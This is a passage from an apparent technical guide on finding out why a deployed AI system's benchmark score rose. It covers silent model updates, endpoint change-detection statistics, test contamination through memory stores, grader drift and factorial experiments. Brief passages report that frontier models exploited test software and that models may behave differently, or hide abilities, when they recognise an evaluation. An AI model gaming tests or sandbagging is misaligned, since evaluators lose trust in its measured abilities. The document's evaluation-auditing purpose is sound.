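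*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to look for dormant abilities. In one experiment, a version of OLMo-2 trained on strings of random tokens, and the outcome differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The proposed explanation is that a prompt can bring out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

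### Models that had never seen the material

Outsiders struggle to prove that a commercial model lacks some knowledge, because they rarely know what was in its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, avoided this problem by removing text about hazardous biology from a body of training data and training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. These models did poorly on tests of hazardous biology, scoring no better than chance in one format, but their unrelated abilities did not noticeably suffer.

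For comparison, the researchers took a model whose training data included the hazardous text and trained it to suppress that knowledge. They then trained the suppressed and the filtered models further on ordinary encyclopaedia articles. The suppression quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores did not change. Unrelated material could therefore bring back latent knowledge but not create missing knowledge.

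The filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when it was in the context window. O'Brien and colleagues prepared 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of scientific papers and tested the models with and without the relevant passage. With the passage, the filtered models did well, as did a model trained on unfiltered data. The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so they tested whether the models could find and use a stated fact, not whether they could carry out a complicated project with what they read.

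The same models largely resisted direct retraining on the missing subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. On easier questions, a single relevant passage therefore immediately gave them an ability that was hard to produce through long training. A supplier may be right that its model lacks some body of knowledge, but a customer's system may still have that knowledge a minute after someone uploads a document.

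One failed experiment by O'Brien and colleagues shows how the generic-prompt check can mislead. They wrote deliberately false documents about the missing subject, expecting these to make the models harder to retrain. Fine-tuning on them often raised the filtered models' scores instead. False statements can't teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect that the documents attuned the models to biological concepts and helped them exploit clues in the questions. A higher score after training on irrelevant or false material can come from a latent ability or from a weakness in the test.

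### Measuring a gain in units of training

The insurer's 13 percentage points are not comparable with 13 points on a mathematics test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain* (CEG). Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training. Take a model trained with compute C that reaches a certain score with the help of some enhancement. If the model would have needed compute C′ to reach that score without the enhancement, then

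CEG = C′ / C.

One of their estimates concerns a program that picks the best of many attempted solutions to mathematics problems. People had improved this program by checking each step of the solutions it learned from, and this added about 8 points to the score. Without the improvement, a model with roughly 200 times as much training compute scored 20 points higher than the smaller one. If equal multiples of compute always add equal numbers of points, the 8 points correspond to

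200<sup>8/20</sup> ≈ 8.

The step-by-step checking therefore helped about as much as eight times the training compute. To do the same calculation for its 13 points, the insurer would need to know how larger and smaller models from the same family score on its 200 questions.

Davidson and colleagues surveyed techniques that developers apply after the initial training. Most improved results on at least one test by as much as a more than fivefold increase in compute would, and several by as much as a more than 20-fold increase would. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a web summary of the same work, gives the range as 5 to 20 times at the top of the page and 5 to 30 times further down. When a technique needed extra training, that training usually cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

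Three of the techniques resemble the routes by which a deployed system takes in new material.

| Technique | Similar route | Highest estimate | On other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Context window | More than 26 | About 2 |
| Fetching similar passages from a database, after some fine-tuning | External store | 43 | 8 to 17 on one, almost no gain on two |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | Weights | 1,700 | 67, 5 and 5 |

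The differences within each row are as important as the highest figures. Davidson and colleagues took their results from papers by other researchers, who may have chosen tests that favored their own methods. When Davidson and colleagues re-estimated the value of asking a model to reason step by step, using data on different models, they got factors between 1.2 and 2 on seven tests, compared with at least 9 on several tests in their original data.

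Later work has done more to refine how the gain is measured than to settle its size. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) examined models trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and estimated a factor of about 10, with individual estimates from 1 to 100. Some of that came from the extra computing these models use for each answer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the gain as a function of compute, f(C), because the same improvement can produce a larger gain in a large model than in a small one. A factor measured on a 2022 model may therefore be quite wrong for a 2026 model.

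### Data that the developer never had

A developer can look for latent abilities before release by trying better prompts and tools, but it cannot test the effect of records it has never seen. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, call this kind of effect *asset gain*, which they define as an increase in capability from combining a model with special assets that the original developers and testers did not have. It is one of their reasons for wanting governance to cover more than the model.

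Their examples are mostly government-held assets, such as classified data and specialised hardware, and they conclude that asset gain concerns a limited number of actors. But their definition also fits ordinary private records, which almost every organisation has. The insurer has thousands of closed claims, each with the original accident report, the contradictory statements and the cause that investigators eventually established. No developer could have measured what a model can do with that collection. At best, a developer could have tested the model on invented claims files and hoped they were similar enough.

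Goemans and colleagues say the size of asset gain is very hard to estimate. To show that it could be large, they cite Davidson and colleagues for the claim that specialised data sets can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 1,000. That figure is not among the main estimates in the Davidson paper. The closest match for a specialised data set is the 1,700 in the table above, which comes from Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM model fine-tuned on 118 gigabytes of scientific papers.

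That number applies to one set of hard mathematics problems, while two easier tests gave a factor of 5. It also depends on a line that Davidson and colleagues fitted to the scores of a few models, and they describe some of the resulting estimates as implausibly high. The estimates depend heavily on the slope of that line. In the earlier calculation, a tenfold increase in compute added about 8.7 points, so an 8-point gain was equivalent to using about 8 times as much compute. If a tenfold increase had added only 2.5 points, the same gain would have been equivalent to using 10<sup>8/2.5</sup>, or about 1,600, times as much. A huge factor can therefore mean that the data helped a great deal or that extra compute did little for that test.

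Comparing models directly gives a smaller factor. Minerva with 8 billion parameters beat PaLM with 540 billion, more than 67 times as many, on the same problems. Even this factor may be too high, because the largest PaLM model had too little training for its size.

Minerva's data also differed from the insurer's records in being a large body of scientific writing. The fine-tuning changed the model's weights and took about 10 per cent as much compute as the original training. The factor of 1,000 is therefore not evidence about restricted records, or about material that a system only reads or stores.

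For some private records, it would make no sense to express the gain as a multiple of training compute. A model with a million times more training compute would still lack the terms the insurer agreed with one client in March, because that text was never in the training data. Davidson and colleagues accept that their measure has no meaning for tasks a model could never do without the enhancement. A plain before-and-after score is more informative in such cases.

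### Do gains spread to unrelated tasks?

If the insurer's system has become better at comparing witness statements, it may also have become better at an untested skill, such as inventing a consistent set of false statements. The evidence that improvement in one skill can extend to others comes mainly from training.

Epoch AI compared models with and without reasoning training across its collection of tests. Scores showed essentially no improvement on about 10 per cent of the tests and rose by more than five points on most of the others. These gains are broad for a kind of training that works best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics, but most of the tests also have answers that are easy to check. Scores barely changed on a test of creative writing and a test of guessing where a photograph was taken. Epoch AI considers it plausible, but not established, that the gains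 extend to ordinary work.

Other training gains were much narrower. Davidson and colleagues found that teaching a model to use a calculator helped only with arithmetic, and that fine-tuning GPT-3 to follow instructions brought no improvement on many standard language tests. Filtering had a similarly narrow effect in *Deep Ignorance*, where removing one subject left the others intact. A gain can also seem to spread when it hasn't. Wu's model solved more mathematics problems after learning word endings, apparently because more of its answers were readable.

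The experiments with stored notes mostly measured success on further tasks of the same kind. They are good evidence that a system can reuse what it stores, but they provide little evidence about unrelated abilities. Dabas and colleagues found that memories could influence unrelated tasks, but the influence was harmful. Goemans and colleagues forecast that continual learning could unlock greater capabilities.

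There is some reason to expect notes to help less with other kinds of task than changed weights do, because changed weights are used in every answer, whereas a note can affect only the questions for which the search program fetches it. The content of the note probably matters too. "Ten WU make an hour" is useless outside repair bills, but "write out each witness's timeline before comparing them" might help with an audit or a police report. Even then the model has to apply the general rule, and in the Kalamang experiments models gained almost nothing from a grammar's explanations. The insurer could easily test this by asking the system to compare contradictory statements in some other field, with and without its accident notes.

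### Does the underlying model matter more?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still consider it minor because they think the base model limits what any addition can achieve. Goemans and colleagues discuss this objection and acknowledge that many of the most impressive results from added tools and programs used models at or near the frontier. One example is Google's Big Sleep, an agent that found a previously unknown software vulnerability.

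A 2024 experiment partly supports the sceptic. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave 195 tasks to agents built on different versions of GPT-4. The version with only its initial training succeeded at about 5 per cent of them. OpenAI's further training raised this to 30 per cent, an improvement comparable to the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then added better prompts, more tools and a program that chose the best of eight possible actions. The success rate reached 38 per cent, but this increase was not statistically significant.

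Once a developer has trained a model well, outsiders may therefore find it hard to bring out much more ability. But METR was trying to bring out what the model could already do, and did not give it a store of private records. The models also date from 2023, and METR expected considerable room for improvement.

Goemans and colleagues reply that base models remain important, but that this does not remove the risk. As widely available abilities improve, more people can achieve dangerous results, even if the most capable systems do not improve. They want to keep controls on models and use other controls as well. Their argument concerns society as a whole and depends on how quickly cheap enhancements spread.

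The objection matters less for a single deployed system. The insurer's model stayed the same for six months, so its quality cannot explain why the score rose in that time. Model quality does affect how much the system gains from new material. Davidson and colleagues report that larger models often benefit more from enhancements. If the supplier installs a better model next year, it may reconcile most contradictory statements even with an empty store, and it may also get more out of the existing notes. It will still need the store to answer the seven questions about the fleet contract.

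## What else can make the measured score rise?

At first, the insurer's staff have only two scores, 60 and 73 per cent, and a change log with no entries. The difference could come from new material in the store, a different model under the same name, test answers that have entered the system, or a change in how the staff run and mark the test.

### Changes by the supplier

A customer's software usually reaches a model through an *endpoint*, an address to which it sends text and the name of a model. Some names refer to one fixed version. Others are *aliases*, which the supplier points to a newer version from time to time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) followed one alias, deepseek-chat, through ten documented releases in 19 months. DeepSeek listed the releases in its public notes, but a customer who never read them would have seen the same name in its settings after the model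 had changed.

All nine suppliers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offer dated or numbered model names. Only five document a way to keep using the same version, and only two publish a list of the versions their aliases currently point to. None lets outsiders verify that the model answering a request is the one described in the supplier's published safety tests.

The best-known evidence that hosted models change dates from 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave GPT-4 the same tasks in March and in June. The share of its programs that ran directly fell from 52 to 10 per cent, according to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026). Critics replied that the test partly measured formatting, since correct code fails to run if the model surrounds it with display markup and the tester executes the whole answer. The opposite formatting change would have produced a steep rise with no gain in programming ability.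 *Test Before You Deploy* describes the fall as happening without a version change, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the two versions were openly different.

The software that runs a model can change too. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made its Claude models worse in August and September 2025. In one, which began on 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a longer context window. This affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised the share to 16 per cent in the worst hour of 31 August. In another, which began on 25 August, a faulty setting sometimes gave unsuitable tokens a high probability, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters.

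The remaining fault began with a problem of numerical precision. Claude's software computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but on some chips the compiler converted part of the calculation to 32 bits. The 16-bit format stores both 0.4005 and 0.4010 as about 0.4004, so two probabilities can be equal in one step and different in a more precise one. Because of such mismatches, the software sometimes excluded the most probable token from the choice. When Anthropic's engineers released a fix on 26 August, they removed an older workaround, which exposed a second error, in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens. This method gave wrong results only when the chip processed certain numbers of requests together, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

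All three faults lowered quality, and repairing them raised it again. Suppose a system normally answers 73 per cent of the insurer's questions correctly, and the staff ran the acceptance test in that worst hour. If every misrouted request had produced a wrong answer, the score would have been 0.84 × 73, or about 61 per cent, and a later test would have shown a rise of 12 points. The real effect was probably much smaller, since Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, according to Anthropic. However, follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first one, so a test run in a single session could have been affected almost throughout or not at all.

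Many products also add instructions that the customer cannot see. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added one to Claude Code, its programming agent, to make it less wordy. The instruction, combined with other changes to the prompt, made the agent's code worse, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's own tests were too narrow to detect a 3 per cent drop in quality from prompt changes. A customer who tested the agent on 18 April and again in May might have recorded an improvement when the agent had only returned to its earlier quality.

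Switching hosts can have a similar effect. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service does not. If the insurer's reports describe injuries, its system might score higher after the IT department moves the same model from Azure to OpenAI's service.

### Detecting a changed model from outside

A customer who cannot inspect a model's weights can still compare its answers from two dates. Answers vary by chance, so the customer needs a *two-sample test*, which estimates whether the two sets of answers could plausibly come from the same probability distribution.

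Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, start by counting k, the number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. If a and a′ are answers from the first date and b and b′ are answers from the second, the test statistic is

D = mean k(a, a′) + mean k(b, b′) − 2 × mean k(a, b).

D is a form of *maximum mean discrepancy*, a measure of the distance between two distributions. Suppose a model describes a photograph as "rear bumper dented" and "rear bumper scratched" in March, and as "damage to rear" and "damage to bumper" in September. If each word is a token, the two March answers agree in two positions, as do the two September answers, and no March answer agrees with a September answer in any position. D is therefore 2 + 2 − 0 = 4. If nothing had changed, answers from different dates would agree about as often as answers from the same date,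 and D would be close to zero.

To test whether D is larger than chance would produce, the program repeatedly shuffles all the answers, splits them into two new groups and recomputes D. The *p-value* is the share of shuffles that give a D at least as large as the real one. Four answers can form two pairs in only three ways, so the p-value in this example could never fall below one third, and a useful test needs far more answers.

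With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected a typical alteration about three times in four (a median *power* of 77.4 per cent). The alterations included hidden watermarks and *quantisation*, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory. Power was much lower when the altered model differed only in using 16-bit numbers. When Gao and colleagues replaced one model with another, the test always detected it, except for some pairs within Meta's Llama family, where it succeeded about 75 per cent of the time. They also checked 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than a dollar each. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released.

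Token probabilities contain more information than the tokens themselves, and some endpoints return the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin and colleagues send a single letter, "x", ask for one token in reply, and repeat this ten times on each occasion. They average each token's log probability and compute

S = (1/n) Σ |ā<sub>i</sub> − b̄<sub>i</sub>|,

where ā<sub>i</sub> and b̄<sub>i</sub> are the averages for token i on the two occasions and n is the number of tokens. If one token moves from −0.1 to −0.3 and another from −2.4 to −1.5, S is (0.2 + 0.9)/2 = 0.55. Shuffling then gives a p-value as before.

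A comparison of methods on 290 slightly altered models measured how often each method gave a higher statistic to an altered model than to an unaltered one. Random guessing would do so 50 per cent of the time.

| Method | Altered model ranked higher | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 91.5% | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 87.8% | $332 |
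| Gao and colleagues' test | 67.0% | $146 |

The log-probability method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters were harder to detect, because one step of adapter training changed a small model's weights thousands of times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning. The method could therefore miss changes in a system that learns from use through an adapter, even though it detects most other changes to the weights.

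Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 endpoints for up to several months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. That is a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes came at random at that rate, an endpoint would have about a 35 per cent chance of at least one in six months (1 − e<sup>−0.43</sup>), which is high enough for the insurer to take seriously. But no supplier confirmed what had happened, and two said they could not share details.

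In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes to a model from its output alone, because only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many suppliers, returned log probabilities. They set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, to zero. A model then nearly always gives the same first token each time it receives the same prompt, except for a few prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied. Even a tiny change in the weights can break such a tie.

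The method sends five of these prompts three times each. Three identical replies to one prompt mean little, because two equally likely replies would produce that result a quarter of the time. All five prompts would do so by chance only about once in 1,000 checks. Hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year, and at that price the method ranked the altered model higher 90 per cent of the time. In a 23-day trial on 53 commercial endpoints, it found lasting changes at eight. One matched a public notice from the host Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a newer one with 14 billion. A customer could easily have measured a real improvement that day even though its own system had learned nothing.

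*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which compares the meanings of answers instead of their exact wording. It sends 800 short requests per check, converts the replies into embeddings and measures the distance between the sets from two checks. It detected a new model version, quantisation and different serving software at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. When the monitor reported a change at the host Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. An alarm like this gives the insurer a date to ask its supplier about, but doesn't show whether the model improved.

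Other methods need different inputs. *You've Changed* (2025) compares the distributions of text features. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) requires a trusted copy of the model that the tester can run. It also considers a dishonest supplier that substitutes another model for only some requests. Such a supplier might recognise test prompts and send them to the right model, so the prompts should look like ordinary traffic. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Governable Individuals* that behavioural tests can detect a replacement only if it behaves differently on those tests.

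To use any of this, the insurer would need replies saved around the time of the acceptance test. It would also need to query the model without its store, because a new note could otherwise set off the alarm. It should read its contract first. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine suppliers either restrict benchmarking or restrict competing uses in terms broad enough that they might cover benchmarking.

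### Test answers that reach the system

Contamination usually means that a model's training data included test questions. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites repeated warnings that contamination makes models seem better at new problems than they are. A deployed system can also encounter test questions later, without being trained on them.

Test answers can enter the shared store through ordinary work. Suppose many of the insurer's 200 questions concern accidents whose claims were still open at the acceptance test. As the claims close, investigators write up the cause of each accident, and a clerk uploads the finished files to the shared store. When the staff repeat the test, the system can look up the official conclusion about the accident it is supposed to analyse. The files are useful for real work, but the score no longer measures how well the system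 analyses a new report.

Web search creates a similar problem for public tests. People discuss the questions, post solutions and copy the data to other sites, so an unchanged system with web access may score higher as the answers spread. The insurer's private questions are safer. Some benchmarks limit the problem by drawing their questions from recent sources, as Ulurmak and Kurban note of LiveBench. An agent that can open files may be able to raise its score without the web. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a METR report in which frontier models exploited the test software or visible test cases instead of doing the task, but they caution that such examples do not establish how common the behaviour is.

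The first test can also contaminate the second. If the staff left the store on during the acceptance test, it may contain notes on all 200 questions. A system that saved only its own answers would tend to repeat the 80 wrong ones along with the 120 right ones, and its score would hardly move. If the staff went through the mistakes with the system afterwards, its notes may include the correct answers, which could raise its score on the second test.

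A short calculation gives the possible size of the effect. Let a be the share of questions the system gets right without help, f the share whose answers are within its reach, and r the probability that it finds and uses such an answer. If the leaked answers are no more common among hard questions than easy ones, the score rises by

f × r × (1 − a),

because help makes no difference to a question the system would have answered correctly anyway. With a at 0.6, a rise of 13 points requires f × r to be 0.325, the equivalent of 65 leaked answers that the system always uses. An uploaded file covering ten of the questions would add about four correct answers at most, or 2 points. A full set of corrected notes from the first test could add 40 points if r were close to one. It can be high once an answer is in the context window, as it was for O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models.

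A gain from contamination should largely disappear when the system answers new questions of the same difficulty about accidents that are not in the store. Mistakes in the answer key can be even better evidence. If the key gives a repair cost as £2,140 instead of £2,410, and the system now also answers £2,140, it has probably copied the key.

### Changes in the test itself

The harness may have changed between the two tests. Suppose the original version accepted "1500" but rejected "£1,500", and a programmer fixed this in May. The system's score would rise even if its answers stayed the same. If the staff kept the answers from the acceptance test, they can check this in minutes by marking them again with the current harness. If the old answers now score 131 instead of 120, the new marking probably accounts for about 11 of the 26 extra correct answers.

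Many harnesses use a language model to grade answers written in ordinary prose, and that model may also sit behind an alias. If the grader accepts a share s of the correct answers and a share w of the wrong ones, the measured score is

a × s + (1 − a) × w.

Suppose the system is right 60 per cent of the time. A grader that accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 15 per cent of wrong ones gives it a score of 54 + 6 = 60 per cent. A more lenient grader that accepts 95 per cent of correct answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones gives it 57 + 16 = 73 per cent. Such a change could account for the insurer's entire rise. Ulurmak and Kurban also list evidence that graders favour their own output, and warn that grading by models adds uncertainty unless evaluators check the grades against human judgement or the task itself. If the insurer's supplier moved both products to models of the same family,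 this favouritism alone might raise the score.

A system can also improve by doing more computation for each answer. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium on 4 March 2026 to reduce delays. Its internal tests had found only slightly worse results on most tasks, but users complained, and it reversed the change on 7 April. Customers who used the models directly were not affected. Tests of Claude Code in late March and late April could therefore differ even with the same model and an empty store. Users do get better answers after such a change, but the improvement comes from a setting, and testers can usually detect it by counting the tokens per answer.

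Chance is unlikely to explain all of the insurer's rise of 26 correct answers. If the system answers question i correctly with probability q<sub>i</sub>, and its answers are independent, the standard deviation of the number correct is √(Σ q<sub>i</sub>(1 − q<sub>i</sub>)). For an expected score of 120 out of 200, this is largest when the system has a 60 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, which gives √48, or 6.9. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of 9.8, so a rise of 26 is 2.7 standard deviations. If the system always gets 80 questions right, always gets 40 wrong and has a 50 per cent chance on each of the other 80, the standard deviation of the difference is 6.3, and a rise of 26 is more than four standard deviations.

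Chance alone could easily produce or hide a smaller change, such as a drop of three percentage points, which is six questions. If the staff ran the test five times and reported only the best score, they would add about eight questions to the score on average in the case with the largest variation. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

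Finally, a model may behave differently because it recognises a test. The insurer's questions might all begin with "Question 14 of 200", which no analyst would write. A model that then checks its work more carefully will score higher than it performs in daily use. Recognition can explain a rise between two dates only if it also became more likely, perhaps because the store now contains notes from the first test. Recognition can also lower the score, if a model avoids displaying an ability when it appears to be under evaluation. Ulurmak and Kurban treat claims about such awareness cautiously, because results depend heavily on the conditions and on how researchers score them. The insurer can get some evidence by putting the same questions into ordinary requests, with the same store and settings, and comparing the scores.

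Several of these explanations can apply at once, in which case the staff need a controlled experiment to separate them. The checks below are quicker and can rule some of them out first.

| Explanation | Characteristic trace | Quickest check |
|---|---|---|
| Model name points to a new version | Style and scores change on one date, even with an empty store | Read the supplier's release notes for that date |
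| New serving software or numerical precision | Stray characters, or errors that come and go with the same prompt | Repeat a few saved prompts at different times of day |
| New hidden instructions | Length, tone or refusals change in the product but not in the model when used directly | Ask the same questions through direct access to the model |
| Test material in new documents | Gains only on questions that the documents cover | Search the store for the test's reports and answers |
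| Answers found on the web | The system opened pages that contain the test | Read the search log, or repeat the test with search off |
| Notes from an earlier test | Wording from the first test returns, including mistakes in the key | Look for entries saved on or just after the test date |
| Revised harness | Old answers also score higher | Mark the saved answers again with the current harness |
| Different grading model | The grader passes more wrong answers | Have a person mark a sample of old and new answers |
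| More computation per answer | Longer waits and more tokens per answer | Compare usage records for the two tests |
| Random variation | Different questions change from right to wrong on each run | Run the test several times on the same day |
| Recognition of the test | Better answers to labelled test questions than to the same questions in ordinary work | Put a sample of test questions into ordinary requests |

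## How can an organisation find out what caused a gain?

Quick checks can rule out a revised harness or a new model version. To find out how much each remaining cause contributed, the insurer's staff have to rerun the test with parts of the system switched off or restored to their earlier state. Suppose two possible causes remain: the store has filled up over six months, and the supplier has now confirmed that the product also adjusts its weights during use. This version of the example leaves out the spreadsheet program, so nothing else has changed since the acceptance test.

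### Is the rise larger than chance?

When the staff compare the two sets of answers question by question, they find that 38 answers went from wrong to right and 12 went from right to wrong.

| | Wrong now | Right now |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at acceptance | 42 | 38 |
| Right at acceptance | 12 | 108 |

Only the 50 changed answers help to decide whether the system has changed. Suppose it has not, and has the same probability q of answering a given question correctly on both dates. The probability of a wrong answer followed by a right one is (1 − q)q, and the probability of a right answer followed by a wrong one is q(1 − q), which is the same. The 50 changes should therefore split about evenly, like tosses of a coin. *McNemar's test*, which dates from 1947, measures how uneven the split is:

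(b − c)² / (b + c) = (38 − 12)² / 50 = 13.5,

where b and c are the numbers of changes in each direction. If nothing had changed, this statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5 per cent of the time. A split at least as uneven as 38 to 12 has a probability of about 0.0003, so chance is a very poor explanation.

Calculating the coin-toss probability exactly is safer when few answers change. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example in which a new method fixes eight of 20 problems and breaks one. The statistic is 5.4, which gives an approximate probability of 0.02, but the exact probability is 0.04.

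Pairing the answers makes the comparison more precise because a hard question tends to be hard on both dates. If x and y are the scores on the same n questions, the average difference has the variance

(s<sub>x</sub>² + s<sub>y</sub>² − 2 Cov(x, y)) / n,

as Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, explains. The covariance is positive when the system tends to get the same questions right both times. For the insurer, the two variances are 0.240 and 0.197 and the covariance is 0.102, so the rise of 13 points has a standard error of 3.4 points. If the staff had kept only the two totals, they would have had to leave out the covariance, and the standard error would have been 4.7 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 20 points with pairing and from 4 to 22 without it.

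Pairing helps more when the two systems are more alike. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) consider two versions of a model that each answer half the questions correctly and disagree on a tenth of them. Ignoring the pairing would overstate the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2. In one experiment, they found that a drop of only 0.79 per cent in a quantised Llama model's accuracy was very unlikely to be due to chance.

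McNemar's test assumes that the changes are independent, but a faulty server can spoil many answers in one run, and five questions about the same accident report may all improve because of one note. Repeating the whole test on different days guards against server faults. Jarmak once found that one set-up of a coding agent led another by 0.054 on a set of tasks, including a lead of 0.300 on one task. After three runs of each set-up, the overall lead was 0.0035 and the lead on that task had disappeared, and she recommends at least three runs. The staff should average the runs for each question before comparing dates, because 600 answers to 200 questions contain less information than answers to 600 different questions.

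The questions must also be the same in substance. Jarmak abandoned a planned paired comparison because, although the task names matched, only one arm altered the code before the agent saw it. Question 14 may have become easier if someone at the insurer has rescanned the accident reports more clearly since the acceptance test.

### Questions that were already in the store

A search of the store finds the answers to ten of the 200 questions in closed claim files that a clerk uploaded. The system answered three of these ten correctly at acceptance and now answers nine. On the other 190 questions, correct answers rose from 117 to 137, a gain of 10.5 percentage points rather than 13. If the six extra correct answers were the only changes among the ten, then on the other 190 the system gained 32 correct answers and lost 12. McNemar's statistic is then 20²/44, or 9.1, so the rise is still much larger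 than chance would normally produce.

Staff should search the store to decide which questions to remove before they look at which answers improved. If they searched only for reasons to discard improved answers, they could make any gain look smaller than it was.

### Testing the store and the weights separately

A memory store may have grown without causing the gain. *VibeMemBench* (2026) tests coding agents on 111 programming tasks. Each comparison keeps the model, tools and budget the same and changes only what the agent receives from memory. Across 12 combinations of three models and four existing memory programs, the agent solved no more tasks than it did without memory in 11.

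The insurer's staff therefore test every combination of the original or current weights with an empty or accumulated store. Statisticians call this a *factorial experiment*. They use all 200 questions, with these results:

| | Empty store | Accumulated store |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 120 | 142 |
| Current weights | 124 | 146 |

The accumulated store adds 22 correct answers with either set of weights, and the current weights add four with either store. About six of the store's 22 probably come from leaked answers, which the staff can check by recounting without those ten questions. The best estimate is therefore that 16 of the 26 extra answers come from useful material in the store, six from leaked answers and four from the weights.

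The contributions add up neatly because the two factors do not interact. The interaction is the store's effect with the current weights minus its effect with the original ones:

(146 − 124) − (142 − 120) = 0.

Suppose the staff had instead found 125 correct answers with only the accumulated store and 121 with only the current weights. The store alone would have added five correct answers and the weights alone one, but together they would still have added 26. The other 20 would come from the interaction between the two changes, perhaps because the current weights had made the model better at using its notes. The staff could not then meaningfully divide the gain between the two changes, and undoing either one would remove most of it.

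A negative interaction would matter more to anyone trying to reverse a gain. If the store alone brought the score to 140 and the weights alone brought it to 138, the interaction would be −12. The system might have learned the same lessons in both its notes and its weights. Clearing the store would lower the score only from 146 to 138, and most of the new ability would remain.

*VibeMemBench* found interactions of this kind when it gave two models the same stored records. Both models' results changed in 118 cases. In 64 of them, one model improved and the other got worse, and in 61 of those 64, the model that improved was the one that had done worse without the record. This is partly because a record can only lower the score of a model that already solves the task in all four attempts. For the same reason, an insurer's stored records may have fewer wrong answers to correct when the model has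 better weights.

The weights seem to add four answers, which is too few to rely on. Even if four answers improved and none got worse, four coin tosses would all land the same way 12.5 per cent of the time. The comparison can be made in both rows of the table, but if 14 answers improved and six got worse across the two, the probability of a split at least that uneven by chance would still be about 12 per cent. The estimate of the interaction is even less certain, because it combines the chance variation of four runs. If each score has a standard deviation of 4.5 answers, the interaction has a standard deviation of 9, so a real interaction of ten answers could easily show up as zero.

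More runs would help, but five runs of each combination require 4,000 answers, and each additional factor with two settings doubles that number. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested 27 combinations of instructions on 164 problems with five models, which took 22,140 evaluations. Jarmak thinks that changing one component at a time is usually enough to find the first claim that the evidence does not support.

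### When the supplier keeps no old version

If a supplier hosts the model and has not kept the original weights, the staff can't run either test in the top row of the table. They can use the acceptance test score of 120 in place of the test with an empty store if the questions, settings and harness are the same, but they have no substitute for the other test's score of 142.

The staff can still run the current system with and without its accumulated store. The difference between the scores of 146 and 124 is the store's contribution with the current weights, which the insurer needs to know before deciding whether to clear the store. The staff should alternate between the two conditions on the same day, so that any unannounced change by the supplier affects both. When the supplier offers no fixed version, Jarmak advises users to record the dates of a test and to treat later tests as possibly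 affected by changes in the model.

The rise from 120 to 124 is harder to interpret. It combines the effect of the new weights with those of chance and any other changes the supplier has made. The staff also can't calculate the interaction without the missing score for the original weights with the accumulated store. That score might have been 142, or only 125 if the notes were of little use to the original model.

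A new account may help if the supplier adjusts weights separately for each customer. The account should then start with the original weights, and the staff could copy their store into it to obtain the missing score. If all customers share the same weights, the new account will have the current ones. If customers also share a store, the new account may not start with an empty one.

The staff could also give their notes to another model that they run themselves. This would show whether the notes contain something useful, but it would not provide the missing number. *VibeMemBench* tested records that had helped one model on five others. Four improved by 1.1 to 4.5 percentage points and the fifth did not improve, but all five results were compatible with no effect.

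### Which notes produced the gain

The factorial experiment tests the store as a whole. To narrow down the cause, staff can remove one group of notes at a time, such as those on repair firms or fleet contracts, and rerun the test.

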